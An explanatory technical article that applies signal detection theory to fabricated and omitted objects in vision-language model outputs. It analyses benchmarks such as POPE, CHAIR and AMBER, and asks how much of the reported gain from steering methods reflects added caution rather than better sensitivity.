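# Fabricated versus omitted content when steering vision-language models

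## Two kinds of error and the theory that relates them

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and produces text. That text can be wrong about the image in two opposite ways, by fabricating content or by omitting it. Suppose a photograph shows a bathroom with a toilet, a towel and a toothbrush. The description "a bathroom with a toilet, a sink, a towel and a toothbrush" fabricates a sink. The description "a bathroom with a toilet and a towel" is true but omits the toothbrush.

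Inventing the sink is a fabrication, because the model asserts content that the image does not contain. Losing the toothbrush is an omission, because the model denies or leaves out content that the image does contain. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two words for two kinds of "hallucination", the field's usual term for output that the input does not support. In its example of omission, a model answered no when asked whether there was a spoon in a photograph of a person holding one. In its example of fabrication, the model answered yes when asked whether there was a sink in an image containing a toilet.

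Omission is harder to define than fabrication, since no description mentions everything. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, count only objects that matter to the scene, and they distinguish between failing to detect such an object, misnaming it, and leaving it out despite naming it correctly when asked. They compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images and found that the recent ones had almost eliminated missed, misnamed and invented objects. But their prompt asked the recent models for a one-sentence best guess at what was happening and told them to avoid objects that do not help explain the scene. The results are therefore good evidence about how well these models get the gist of a scene, but much weaker evidence about how well a model would list what is on a shelf.

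The two errors trade off. An easy way to stop a model from fabricating sinks is to make it assert less, but it will then also omit more toothbrushes that are in the image. So a lower fabrication rate alone doesn't show whether the model has become better at telling sinks from other things.

### From image to words

A typical vision-language model has a visual encoder, a connector and a language decoder. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) lists all three among the possible sources of hallucination. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the decoder uses for pieces of text, so that image patches and words form one sequence of "tokens". The decoder is a language model. In each layer, its attention mechanism lets each text token draw information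 from the tokens before it, including the image tokens.

After the last layer, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again, so each choice depends on the image, the prompt and all the words produced so far. A sink appears in the caption because the word "sink" scored high enough at some step, not because the model checked a list of objects.

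Words for absent objects can score high. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that when a model captioned images containing a remote control, "TV" and "laptop" had higher average logits than other absent objects, because they often accompany remote controls. Si and colleagues explain the sink in the same way, saying that toilets and sinks appear together throughout the training data and that the model treats part of the toilet as evidence of a sink. Words for present objects can also score low. In the spoon example, Si and colleagues found that the model answered no even though its attention was on the correct region of the image.

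Steering means changing a trained model's output at the time of use, without retraining it. There are three ways to do this. One is to add a vector to the model's internal activations, replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour. Another is to alter the logits before the program picks a token. The third is to leave the model unchanged, generate several candidate texts and keep the one that a separate model scores highest. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) uses the third method with two scorers, one that discourages invented objects and one that encourages coverage, and lets the user adjust the balance between them. Steering methods usually have a number, such as α above, called the steering strength, which sets how large the change is.

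### A threshold on noisy evidence

The theory that connects the two errors began in military electronics, at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. In the same year, Tanner and Swets (1954) applied this approach to people trying to detect a light against a uniformly lit background, in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*.

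Detecting a signal is hard because noise varies, so the same input could come from noise alone or from a weak signal in noise. *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (Tanner, 1961) gives a proof by Fox of the best way to decide. The rule divides how likely the input would be with the signal present by how likely it would be with the signal absent, and answers "yes" whenever the ratio reaches a fixed number W. This maximises the hit rate minus W times the false-alarm rate, where W depends on what is at stake in each error. The proof matters here because it reduces an input as complicated as a photograph to one quantity and one threshold.

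For a vision-language model, the "signal" is the presence of the object in question, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model asserts the object | Model denies it or leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Hit | Miss (omission) |
| Object absent | False alarm (fabrication) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of present objects that the model reports as present, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of absent objects that it reports as present. The other two rates in the table follow from these, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

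Now suppose that the evidence for absent objects follows a bell curve, that the evidence for present objects follows another bell curve of the same width further to the right, and that the two overlap. The model asserts whatever lies to the right of its threshold. Two quantities describe this arrangement, and both can be computed from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.977) is about 2.

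The formulas follow from the positions of the two curves and the threshold. Let P be the mean of the present curve, A the mean of the absent curve and t the threshold, all measured in standard deviations. The share of the present curve to the right of t gives z(H) = P − t, and the same share of the absent curve gives z(F) = A − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels t and leaves the sensitivity, d′ = P − A, which is the distance between the two curves and does not depend on the threshold. Adding z(H) and z(F) and multiplying by −1/2 gives the criterion, c = t − (P + A)/2, which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c is cautious, because the model requires more evidence before it asserts, and a negative c is liberal.

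Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, the formulas break down for a model that always gives the same answer. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark that includes asking whether two photographs show the same individual animal, avoids this by calculating the rate for x "yes" answers out of n as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). If a model says yes to all 50 matching pairs and all 50 non-matching pairs, its accuracy is 50% and both corrected rates are 0.99. Its d′ is zero, which means it does not discriminate between the two kinds of pair, and its c is about −2.3, which indicates an extreme bias toward yes.

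### Three thresholds on one curve

Take a model with d′ = 2 and test it on 1,000 present and 1,000 absent objects, with the threshold in three different places.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Omissions | Fabrications | Share of assertions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (cautious) | 50.0% | 2.3% | 500 | 23 | 96% |
| 0 (neutral) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 159 | 159 | 84% |
| −1 (liberal) | 97.7% | 50.0% | 23 | 500 | 66% |

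The evidence is identical in all three rows. Going from the neutral threshold to the cautious one removes 136 fabrications, about 86% of them, but adds 341 omissions, which a report that counted only fabrications would miss. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, states that, for any observer, a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, and a more lenient one raises both.

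Each row becomes a point, called an operating point, on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Sliding the threshold from one end to the other traces a curve that rises steeply from the bottom left corner and flattens out towards the top right. This is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and each value of d′ has its own. When d′ = 0, the curve is the straight diagonal, where the model is as likely to assert an absent object as a present one. As d′ grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where there are no errors of either kind.

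Moving along a curve trades one error for the other, while moving to a higher curve can reduce both. If d′ rises from 2 to 3 and the threshold stays neutral, the omission and fabrication rates both fall from 16% to 7%. If the threshold instead shifts to keep the fabrication rate at 16%, the omission rate falls to about 2%. To evaluate a claim that a steering method makes a model more truthful about images, one needs to find out whether the method moved the model to a higher curve or only along the old one.

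Accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of error a model makes. The cautious and liberal rows of the table have the same accuracy, 74%, but opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair like this among text-only language models, on a test of whether a model should call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64 on balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so they need opposite corrections.

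Many papers on image description report precision and recall instead. Recall is the same as the hit rate, the share of present objects that the model mentions. Precision, the last column of the table, is the share of mentioned objects that are present. Omissions lower recall and fabrications lower precision, so the pair covers both errors. But precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often the objects in question are present. Testing the same model at the neutral threshold on 100 present and 1,000 absent objects gives about 84 hits and 159 false alarms. Precision falls from 84% to 35%, while H, F, d′ and c stay the same.

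### Hallucination as a detection problem

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) applies this framework to hallucination in general. It proposes measuring AI systems with the tools of mathematical psychology, including signal detection theory, and adding a profile of each system's tendencies to existing benchmark scores. In this account, a model must either assert an answer or abstain, whether or not it has enough evidence to justify the answer. It may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which is a failure of sensitivity, or because its criterion is too liberal. The paper also counts it as a failure when a model abstains despite having enough evidence.

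The theory fits images closely but not exactly. It treats abstention, or declining to answer, as the alternative to making a claim. If a model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains a spoon that is there, it has made a false claim rather than abstained, whereas a caption that leaves out the spoon makes no claim about it. Both count as omissions, but a reader can more easily forgive the caption.

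One threshold can govern both omissions and fabrications even if they have separate causes, as Si and colleagues argue. They attribute omissions to low confidence in features that the model has picked up correctly, and fabrications to false associations learned from the training data. The theory covers only how strong the evidence for an object is, whatever produced it. The sink, which gets its score from the toilet, is an absent object far to the right on its curve, and the spoon is a present object far to the left on its own. Separate causes do suggest separate repairs. Weakening the false associations would pull in the absent curve without affecting the spoon, which would improve sensitivity.

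The evidence so far on whether language models behave as the theory assumes comes mostly from text. The central assumption is that pressure on a model's readiness to answer one way changes the criterion, c, but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking models to judge whether texts were AI-written while telling them that either 20% or 80% were. The assumption held approximately. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated. Since c depends on the prompt as well as the model, rewording the prompt can change it.

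Steering can shift the criterion in the same way. Dong and colleagues added a direction to the activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which raised the share of cases in which it called a tool from 37% to 55%. The criterion went from +0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy fell by about three points. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) likewise reports a large shift in criterion and no improvement in discrimination for a vision-language model that assesses building damage.

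Temperature can change sensitivity as well as the criterion, even though it only rescales the logits. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small language models answering factual questions, using the probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve, a measure of sensitivity that runs from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect separation. The models also got fewer questions right. Temperature changes which answer the model gives, so the items being judged change along with the criterion. The same could happen in captioning, where changing an early word can alter the rest of the caption.

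Cacioli also found that the two evidence curves had different widths in all 42 conditions, with the curve for correct answers wider. The formulas above assume equal widths. If the absent curve is 0.6 times as wide as the present curve, which is within the range Cacioli measured, and the means lie two standard deviations of the absent curve apart, a threshold at the mean of the absent curve gives a d′ of 1.2. Raising the threshold by one such standard deviation increases d′ to 1.6, and raising it by another increases it to 2.0, even though the evidence is unchanged. A steering method that only made the model more cautious would therefore appear to have made it better at telling present from absent content. Measuring H and F at several thresholds and comparing the whole curves of H against F avoids this problem.

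## Measuring the two errors with yes/no questions

To calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, an evaluator must know which objects are and aren't in each image. The easiest way to use this information is to ask the model about one object at a time. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". POPE is now the most widely used test for invented objects, according to *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025).

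### How POPE works

The usual version of POPE has 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection whose annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every image. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects the annotators marked and three about objects they did not. That makes 1,500 questions with the answer yes and 1,500 with the answer no.

POPE has three versions, called splits, with the same photographs and yes-questions but different absent objects to ask about. The random split uses absent objects chosen at random. The popular split uses objects that are common in the whole collection but missing from the photograph. The adversarial split uses absent objects that often appear with the ones in the photograph, such as a sink when the photograph shows a toilet.

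In signal detection terms, the curve for present objects stays in place across the splits, while the curve for absent objects moves to the right. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives the counts for 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B answers yes for 1,402 of the present objects in every split, but its false alarms rise from 60 on the random split to 229 on the popular split and 361 on the adversarial split. With these counts, d′ falls from 3.26 to 2.54 to 2.22.

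The model's criterion, c, also appears to change, from +0.12 on the random split to −0.40 on the adversarial one. This is because the midpoint from which c is measured moves with the absent curve, not because the model has become more willing to say yes. So c can be used to compare two methods on the same split, but not one method across two splits.

### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

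F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 formula leaves out correct rejections, so a liberal model scores higher than an equally accurate cautious one. In the earlier example with d′ = 2, the cautious and liberal thresholds both gave 74% accuracy, but their F1 scores would be 0.66 and 0.79. A model that always says yes gets 0.67, and one that always says no gets 0. Some early models answered yes to almost every question. MultiModal-GPT, for example, said yes to 99.97% of the questions on the random split and had an F1 of 0.667.

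Two of the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested show how far F1 and sensitivity can diverge.

| Model | Split | Hits | False alarms | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | Random | 1,402 | 60 | 94.7% | 3.26 | +0.12 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Random | 1,195 | 10 | 88.4% | 3.30 | +0.82 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | Adversarial | 1,402 | 361 | 85.9% | 2.22 | −0.40 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Adversarial | 1,195 | 64 | 86.6% | 2.55 | +0.45 |

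On the random split, InternVL2.5-26B's F1 is six points higher than PaliGemma2-3B's, but the two models separate present from absent objects about equally well. The gap arises because PaliGemma2-3B has a higher threshold for answering yes. On the adversarial split, their F1 scores are almost the same, but PaliGemma2-3B separates present from absent objects better. Accuracy can also misrepresent how well a model separates them, though it weights the two errors equally.

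Errors in the answer key also distort d′ and c. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the official yes answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, while only 1.7% of the official no answers were wrong. One photograph labelled as containing a motorcycle actually shows a scooter. A model that correctly answers no is scored as a miss, which makes it look more cautious than it is. On the corrected random split, InternVL2.5-26B has 9 misses and 111 false alarms. Its d′ rises to about 3.9, and its c falls from +0.12, which is slightly cautious, to about −0.47, which is liberal (biased toward answering yes).

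The relabelling almost doubled the number of false alarms on the random split for most models. *DASH* (2025) also found much label noise among the false positives that remain on POPE, and concluded that the benchmark is saturated. Small differences on the random split therefore mean little for the strongest models. POPE is still informative about the older, weaker models on which researchers test most steering methods.

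### How much of a steering gain is caution?

*CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) steers LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model common in this research. The method adds a vector to the outputs of 100 attention heads, the units within each layer that draw information from other tokens. The vector is the average difference between the heads' outputs when the model is asked to describe the image and when it is asked some other question. Unusually for this literature, the paper reports the full counts of right and wrong answers on two POPE splits, so d′ and c can be calculated.

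| Split | Model | Hits | False alarms | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Unsteered | 1,360 | 274 | 90.7% | 18.3% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular | Steered | 1,277 | 120 | 85.1% | 8.0% | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random | Unsteered | 1,340 | 197 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random | Steered | 1,290 | 83 | 86.0% | 5.5% | 2.68 | +0.26 |

For the first row, z(H) is 1.321 and z(F) is −0.905. Their difference, 2.226, is d′, and minus half their sum, −0.208, is c.

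On the popular split, steering removed 154 fabrications and added 83 omissions. If it had only moved the criterion from −0.21 to +0.18 and left d′ at 2.23, false alarms would have fallen from 274 to about 147. The more cautious criterion alone can therefore account for 127 of the 154 fabrications removed, or 83%. But hits would have fallen to about 1,236, and the steered model kept 1,277. The rise in sensitivity accounts for the 41 additional hits and the remaining 27 fabrications removed.

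Caution accounts for most of the drop in fabrications in either order of calculation, but the exact share depends on the order. If sensitivity rises first and the criterion moves afterwards, the share is 73%. On the random split, the two orders give 74% and 60%.

With steering, accuracy on the popular split rose from 86.2% to 88.6%. Moving the unsteered model's threshold to the neutral point would have raised it only to 86.7%, so if the equal-width model is right, a cautious shift could not have produced most of the gain.

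There is a complication, which is that the paper's main results use a different baseline. They give accuracy and F1, and on a balanced test those two numbers determine the hit rate:

H = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

The false-alarm rate is then H − (2 × accuracy − 1), where H is the hit rate. In the main results, accuracy on the popular split rose from 81.88% to 88.32% and F1 from 80.06% to 87.95%. These figures imply that the hit rate rose from 72.8% to 85.2%, while the false-alarm rate barely changed, from 9.0% to 8.6%. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from 1.95 to 2.41 and c fell from +0.37 to +0.16.

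So the same method made the model more cautious in one set of results and less cautious in the other. The steered model behaves nearly the same in both, but the unsteered model differs. The main results used direct sampling, which draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues do not say how they produced the counts or why the unsteered results differ.

### Reading off the answer

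One reason a baseline can move is that evaluators can convert the model's output into a yes or no in different ways. They can search the generated text for the word or compare the logits of certain tokens. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) show in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* that comparing logits can go badly wrong.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has several tokens each for "yes" and "no", which differ in capitalisation and in whether they begin with a space. On 9,000 POPE questions, the model always answered with a capitalised word with a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak found that a two-token readout in their evaluation code was comparing the lower-case tokens without a space, which the model never produced. They replaced it with an eight-token readout, which recovers the model's actual answer by comparing the highest-scoring form of "yes" with the highest-scoring form of "no".

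| Split | Yes rate, two-token | Yes rate, eight-token | d′, two-token | d′, eight-token | c, two-token | c, eight-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.760 | 0.452 | 1.58 | 1.95 | −0.94 | +0.19 |
| Popular | 0.707 | 0.434 | 1.88 | 2.26 | −0.82 | +0.31 |
| Random | 0.644 | 0.411 | 2.21 | 2.72 | −0.66 | +0.54 |

The adversarial row comes from 1,438 hits and 842 false alarms under the two-token readout, and 1,174 hits and 182 false alarms under the eight-token readout. The model and its answers are the same in both cases. Changing only the readout, from eight tokens to two, moves the criterion from slightly cautious to very liberal. The shift is more than 1.1, about three times as large as the one steering produced in the counts from *CAST*.

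It also lowers d′ by 0.37 or more, so it changes more than the criterion. The two-token readout never turned a yes into a no. On the adversarial split, it turned 924 of the model's 1,644 no answers into yes, which corrected 81% of the misses but also made half of the correct rejections wrong. The unused tokens seem to carry some information about whether the model leans toward yes or no, but less than the tokens it uses.

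On the adversarial split, the choice of readout changes F1 by 6.1 points. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B on this split. Five report a gain smaller than 6.1 points, and none states its readout. The gains may still be real, since a paper that uses one readout throughout can make a fair comparison, but comparing a steered model from one paper with a baseline from another is unreliable. Jayakumar and Thilak ran their model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have shifted their baseline.

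They recommend looking up the yes and no tokens in each model's own vocabulary, logging the first token the model generates, and publishing the answer to every question. A fixed token list can fail completely on another model. The eight-token list for LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2-VL an F1 of zero. Searching the text can also fail. On InstructBLIP, the search picked up the wrong word and scored the model as if it always said yes.

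### The bias towards yes

Many vision-language models answer yes too often. *HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark of misleading images and questions, has two simple measures of this. The first is the share of yes answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. The second is the share of wrong answers that are yes, which is 0.5 for an unbiased model on a balanced test. For the two readouts above, the second measure is 0.93 and 0.36 on the adversarial split. Both measures are easier to explain than c, but the first also depends on sensitivity. With c fixed at +1 on a balanced test, the share of yes answers is 24 percentage points too low for a model with d′ = 2 and 8 points too low for a model with d′ = 4.

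Training can reverse a bias toward "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test with pairs of similar images and questions. After training on preferences between better and worse answers, the models said "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes this to better perception and reasoning. But a stricter criterion for saying "yes" would also reduce the number of "yes" answers, and the models went past the neutral point, which suggests that the criterion did change.

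A common explanation for the bias is that the answer to most questions in the training data is yes. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) propose that it comes from how the model distributes its attention. The decoder gives a large part of its attention to the input before the image, mainly a start token and a standing instruction called the system prompt, although this input carries little information. On their account, this leaves too little attention for the image and the question, so the model defaults to answering yes.

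To test this, they set the attention to the system prompt to zero in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and redistributed it between the image and the question. The yes rate on Winoground, a test of captions that differ only in word order, fell from 95% to 75%, where 50% would be correct. Removing the attention without redistributing it had almost no effect. On HallusionBench, giving all the removed attention to the question lowered the yes rate from 90% to 39%, while giving it all to the image lowered the rate only to 66%. This is evidence against the popular idea that these models simply give too little attention to the image.

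Chan and colleagues report accuracy and yes rates. When half of the correct answers are yes, H = accuracy + yes rate − 0.5 and F = yes rate − accuracy + 0.5. Four of their benchmarks meet that condition and have questions about the content of images in pairs or by object.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
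| Winoground | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| POPE, adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |
| POPE, popular | 88.0% → 87.8% | 2.36 → 2.50 | −0.11 → +0.38 |
| POPE, random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |

In the first three rows, accuracy rises by four to six points but sensitivity does not rise. The model was so biased towards answering yes that any shift towards no was bound to raise accuracy.

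The criterion, c, also explains why the intervention improved accuracy on POPE's adversarial split and lowered it on the other two. It rose by about 0.5 on all three splits, which brought the model closer to neutral on the adversarial split, where it had been biased toward "yes", but made it too cautious on the random split, where it had been neutral. Chan and colleagues instead suggest that the adversarial split requires fine visual detail, which the extra attention provides. Attention to the system prompt does seem to affect the yes bias, at least in the LLaVA family, where they did most of their tests, but the evidence that it improves the model's visual perception is weaker.

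Their figures also add to the unexplained differences between baselines. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5-7B has a hit rate of 90% on the popular split in their tests, 91% in the counts from *CAST*, 79% in Jayakumar and Thilak's corrected readout and 73% in the main results of *CAST*, even though the objects present are the same each time. Across these four measurements, c runs from −0.21 to +0.37, so calling LLaVA-1.5-7B liberal or cautious makes little sense without describing the test set-up.

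### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations assume two bell curves of equal width and a threshold that moves independently of them. The easiest problem to fix is a rate of exactly 0 or 1. An alternative to the correction described earlier changes only these extreme values, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses it for people who judge whether images show a hazard. The two corrections give nearly identical results, but both put a ceiling on d′ that depends on the number of questions. A perfect score gives a d′ of about 4.7 with 50 questions of each kind and 6.8 with 1,500. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* therefore pools the counts from all species before calculating d′.

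The best evidence on whether the criterion (c) can move without changing d′ comes from the text models in *Represented but misread*. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% changed c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but they are not negligible next to the d′ gains of 0.22 and 0.31 in the counts from *CAST*.

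The effect of a stated base rate on a model's answers also varies greatly. Raising the rate from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal observer would shift the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterward, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. POPE splits its answers evenly between yes and no, but a deployed system will usually face a different base rate.

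Asking a model to be careful may also fail to shift the criterion, c, without affecting sensitivity. When Cacioli gave two text models a conservative system prompt, c changed by at most 0.11 and sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

The assumption of equal widths matters most for steering. One can test it by plotting z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds, a graph known as the z-ROC. Let the absent curve have mean 0 and width 1, and let the present curve have mean m and width σ. At threshold t, z(F) = −t and z(H) = (m − t)/σ, which means that

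z(H) = m/σ + z(F)/σ

This is a straight line with slope s = 1/σ, the width of the absent curve divided by the width of the present curve. Equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli found unequal widths in text models, corresponding to slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, with the lowest in models trained to follow instructions. For people in memory experiments, the slope is typically about 0.8.

Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Don't use d′ for visual detection*, report the same asymmetry for people who try to detect a visual target. Across eleven datasets, d′ overestimated how well people performed, and a conservative criterion could inflate it further. They recommend dₐ, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two widths:

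dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

With s = 1 this is just d′. The gains from steering in the *CAST* counts shrink as the assumed slope falls.

| Assumed slope | Gain in dₐ, popular split | Gain in dₐ, random split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

If the slope is 0.56, steering on the popular split only made the model more cautious. That slope is within the range Cacioli measured, though nobody has shown that the range applies to vision-language models deciding whether an object is present. On the random split, the gain would be zero only at a slope of 0.35, which is lower than any Cacioli measured, so some real improvement there seems likely. Each gain in d′ also has a standard error of roughly 0.09, given 1,500 questions of each kind and treating the steered and unsteered runs as independent.

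The intervention by Chan and colleagues does worse. Its small gains in d′ on POPE would disappear at slopes of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.82, all ordinary values. On Winoground and NaturalBench, where the model also became more cautious, d′ fell even though greater caution should inflate it if the slope is below 1. The POPE gains of contrastive decoding, which changes the logits, need the same check.

Researchers can measure sensitivity without guessing the slope. *Represented but misread* records how much more probable one answer is than the other for every text, and calculates sensitivity as √2 × z(AUC), where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. This measure does not depend on the model's threshold, and it equals dₐ for bell curves of any width. The same method would work on POPE without extra questions. An evaluator would save the difference between the yes and no logits for each question, then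 count hits and false alarms at many thresholds, with and without steering. If steering only adds caution, the two ROC curves will coincide.

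## Measuring the two errors in free descriptions

A yes/no test fixes in advance which objects the model must judge. In a free description, the model chooses what to mention and usually doesn't say that an object is absent. To score the description, an evaluator has to pick out the object words and compare them with a list of what the image contains.

### Counting objects in a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the standard measure of invented objects, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program turns each word of the caption into the singular and matches it to one of MSCOCO's 80 object types, using a list of synonyms. "Player" counts as a person, and "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators marked it or if people mentioned it in their own captions of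 the same photograph. CHAIR needs both sources because annotators marked only dining tables, for instance, while people call many other things tables. There are two scores:

CHAIR-i = fabricated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one fabricated object / all captions

Neither score measures omissions, which Rohrbach and colleagues set aside because a caption is a summary. Later papers often add object recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes recall to check that a method does not reduce fabrication by leaving out real content.

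AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), measures both errors on 1,004 images. Its annotators used 337 object types and included background such as floors and carpets. Its "coverage" metric is object recall.

The bathroom photograph described earlier shows a toilet, a towel and a toothbrush. Suppose the caption is "a bathroom with a toilet, a sink, a towel and a toothbrush". CHAIR does not count the towel, which is not one of the 80 types. Of the three mentioned objects it counts, only the sink is fabricated, so CHAIR-i is 1/3. The caption includes both the toilet and the toothbrush, so recall is 2/2. If AMBER's annotators had listed the toilet, towel, toothbrush, wall and floor, AMBER would count four mentioned objects, one of them fabricated, and the caption would cover three of the five listed objects.

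| Caption mentions | CHAIR-i | Recall | CHAIR-i on AMBER | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet, sink, towel, toothbrush | 33% | 100% | 25% | 60% |
| Toilet, towel | 0% | 50% | 0% | 40% |

The scores depend on the list, so results from the two benchmarks are not comparable. The averaging differs too. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER averages the scores of individual captions, while CHAIR pools the mentions from all captions. If one caption mentions two objects and another mentions ten, and each contains one fabrication, averaging gives 30% and pooling gives 17%.

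CHAIR-s also rises with the amount a model says. If each mention has an independent probability q of being false, a caption with n mentions contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each mention independently has a 5% chance of being fabricated, a caption with five mentions has a 23% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance. In the AMBER results, 4.6% of the objects that GPT-4V mentioned were fabricated, compared with 5.5% for Qwen-VL. But 31% of GPT-4V's captions contained at least one fabrication, compared with 24% of Qwen-VL's. GPT-4V probably had more chances to make a mistake because it covered 67% of the annotated objects, while Qwen-VL covered 49%.

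AMBER's overall score averages 1 − CHAIR-i with the F1 score on a set of yes/no questions. The overall score leaves out coverage, so a model can omit objects from its captions without losing points.

### Why a caption has no false-alarm rate

Object recall is a hit rate, but captions have no matching false-alarm rate. Calculating one would require dividing the number of fabricated objects by the number of absent objects the model could have named, and nobody can list all of those absent objects.

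Restricting the count to a fixed vocabulary still leaves d′ dependent on the vocabulary's size. Suppose a model mentions 78% of the objects present and invents one object per image. If three of CHAIR's 80 types are present, the false-alarm rate is 1/77 and d′ is 3.0. If ten of AMBER's 337 types are present, the same behaviour gives a false-alarm rate of 1/327 and a d′ of 3.5. The model looks more sensitive only because the list is longer, and most of the extra items are objects no model would mention for that image, such as an elephant in a bathroom.

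A list of absent objects that a model is likely to hallucinate would work better. AMBER has one for each image. Its "Cog" score counts how often captions mention these objects, but divides by the total number of objects mentioned. Dividing by the length of the list instead would give a false-alarm rate for the listed objects, much like POPE's adversarial split. This rate would still miss hallucinated objects that the annotators did not anticipate.

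Radiologists have the same problem, because someone reading a chest X-ray can mark any number of suspicious spots, and no one can count the places where a wrong mark could have gone. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that ordinary ROC analysis applies only when there is one yes/no decision per case. Free-response ROC analysis keeps the hit rate on the vertical axis but puts the average number of false marks per case on the horizontal axis. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* uses this method to evaluate a mammography system, plotting the share of malignant lesions it found against false positives per mammogram.

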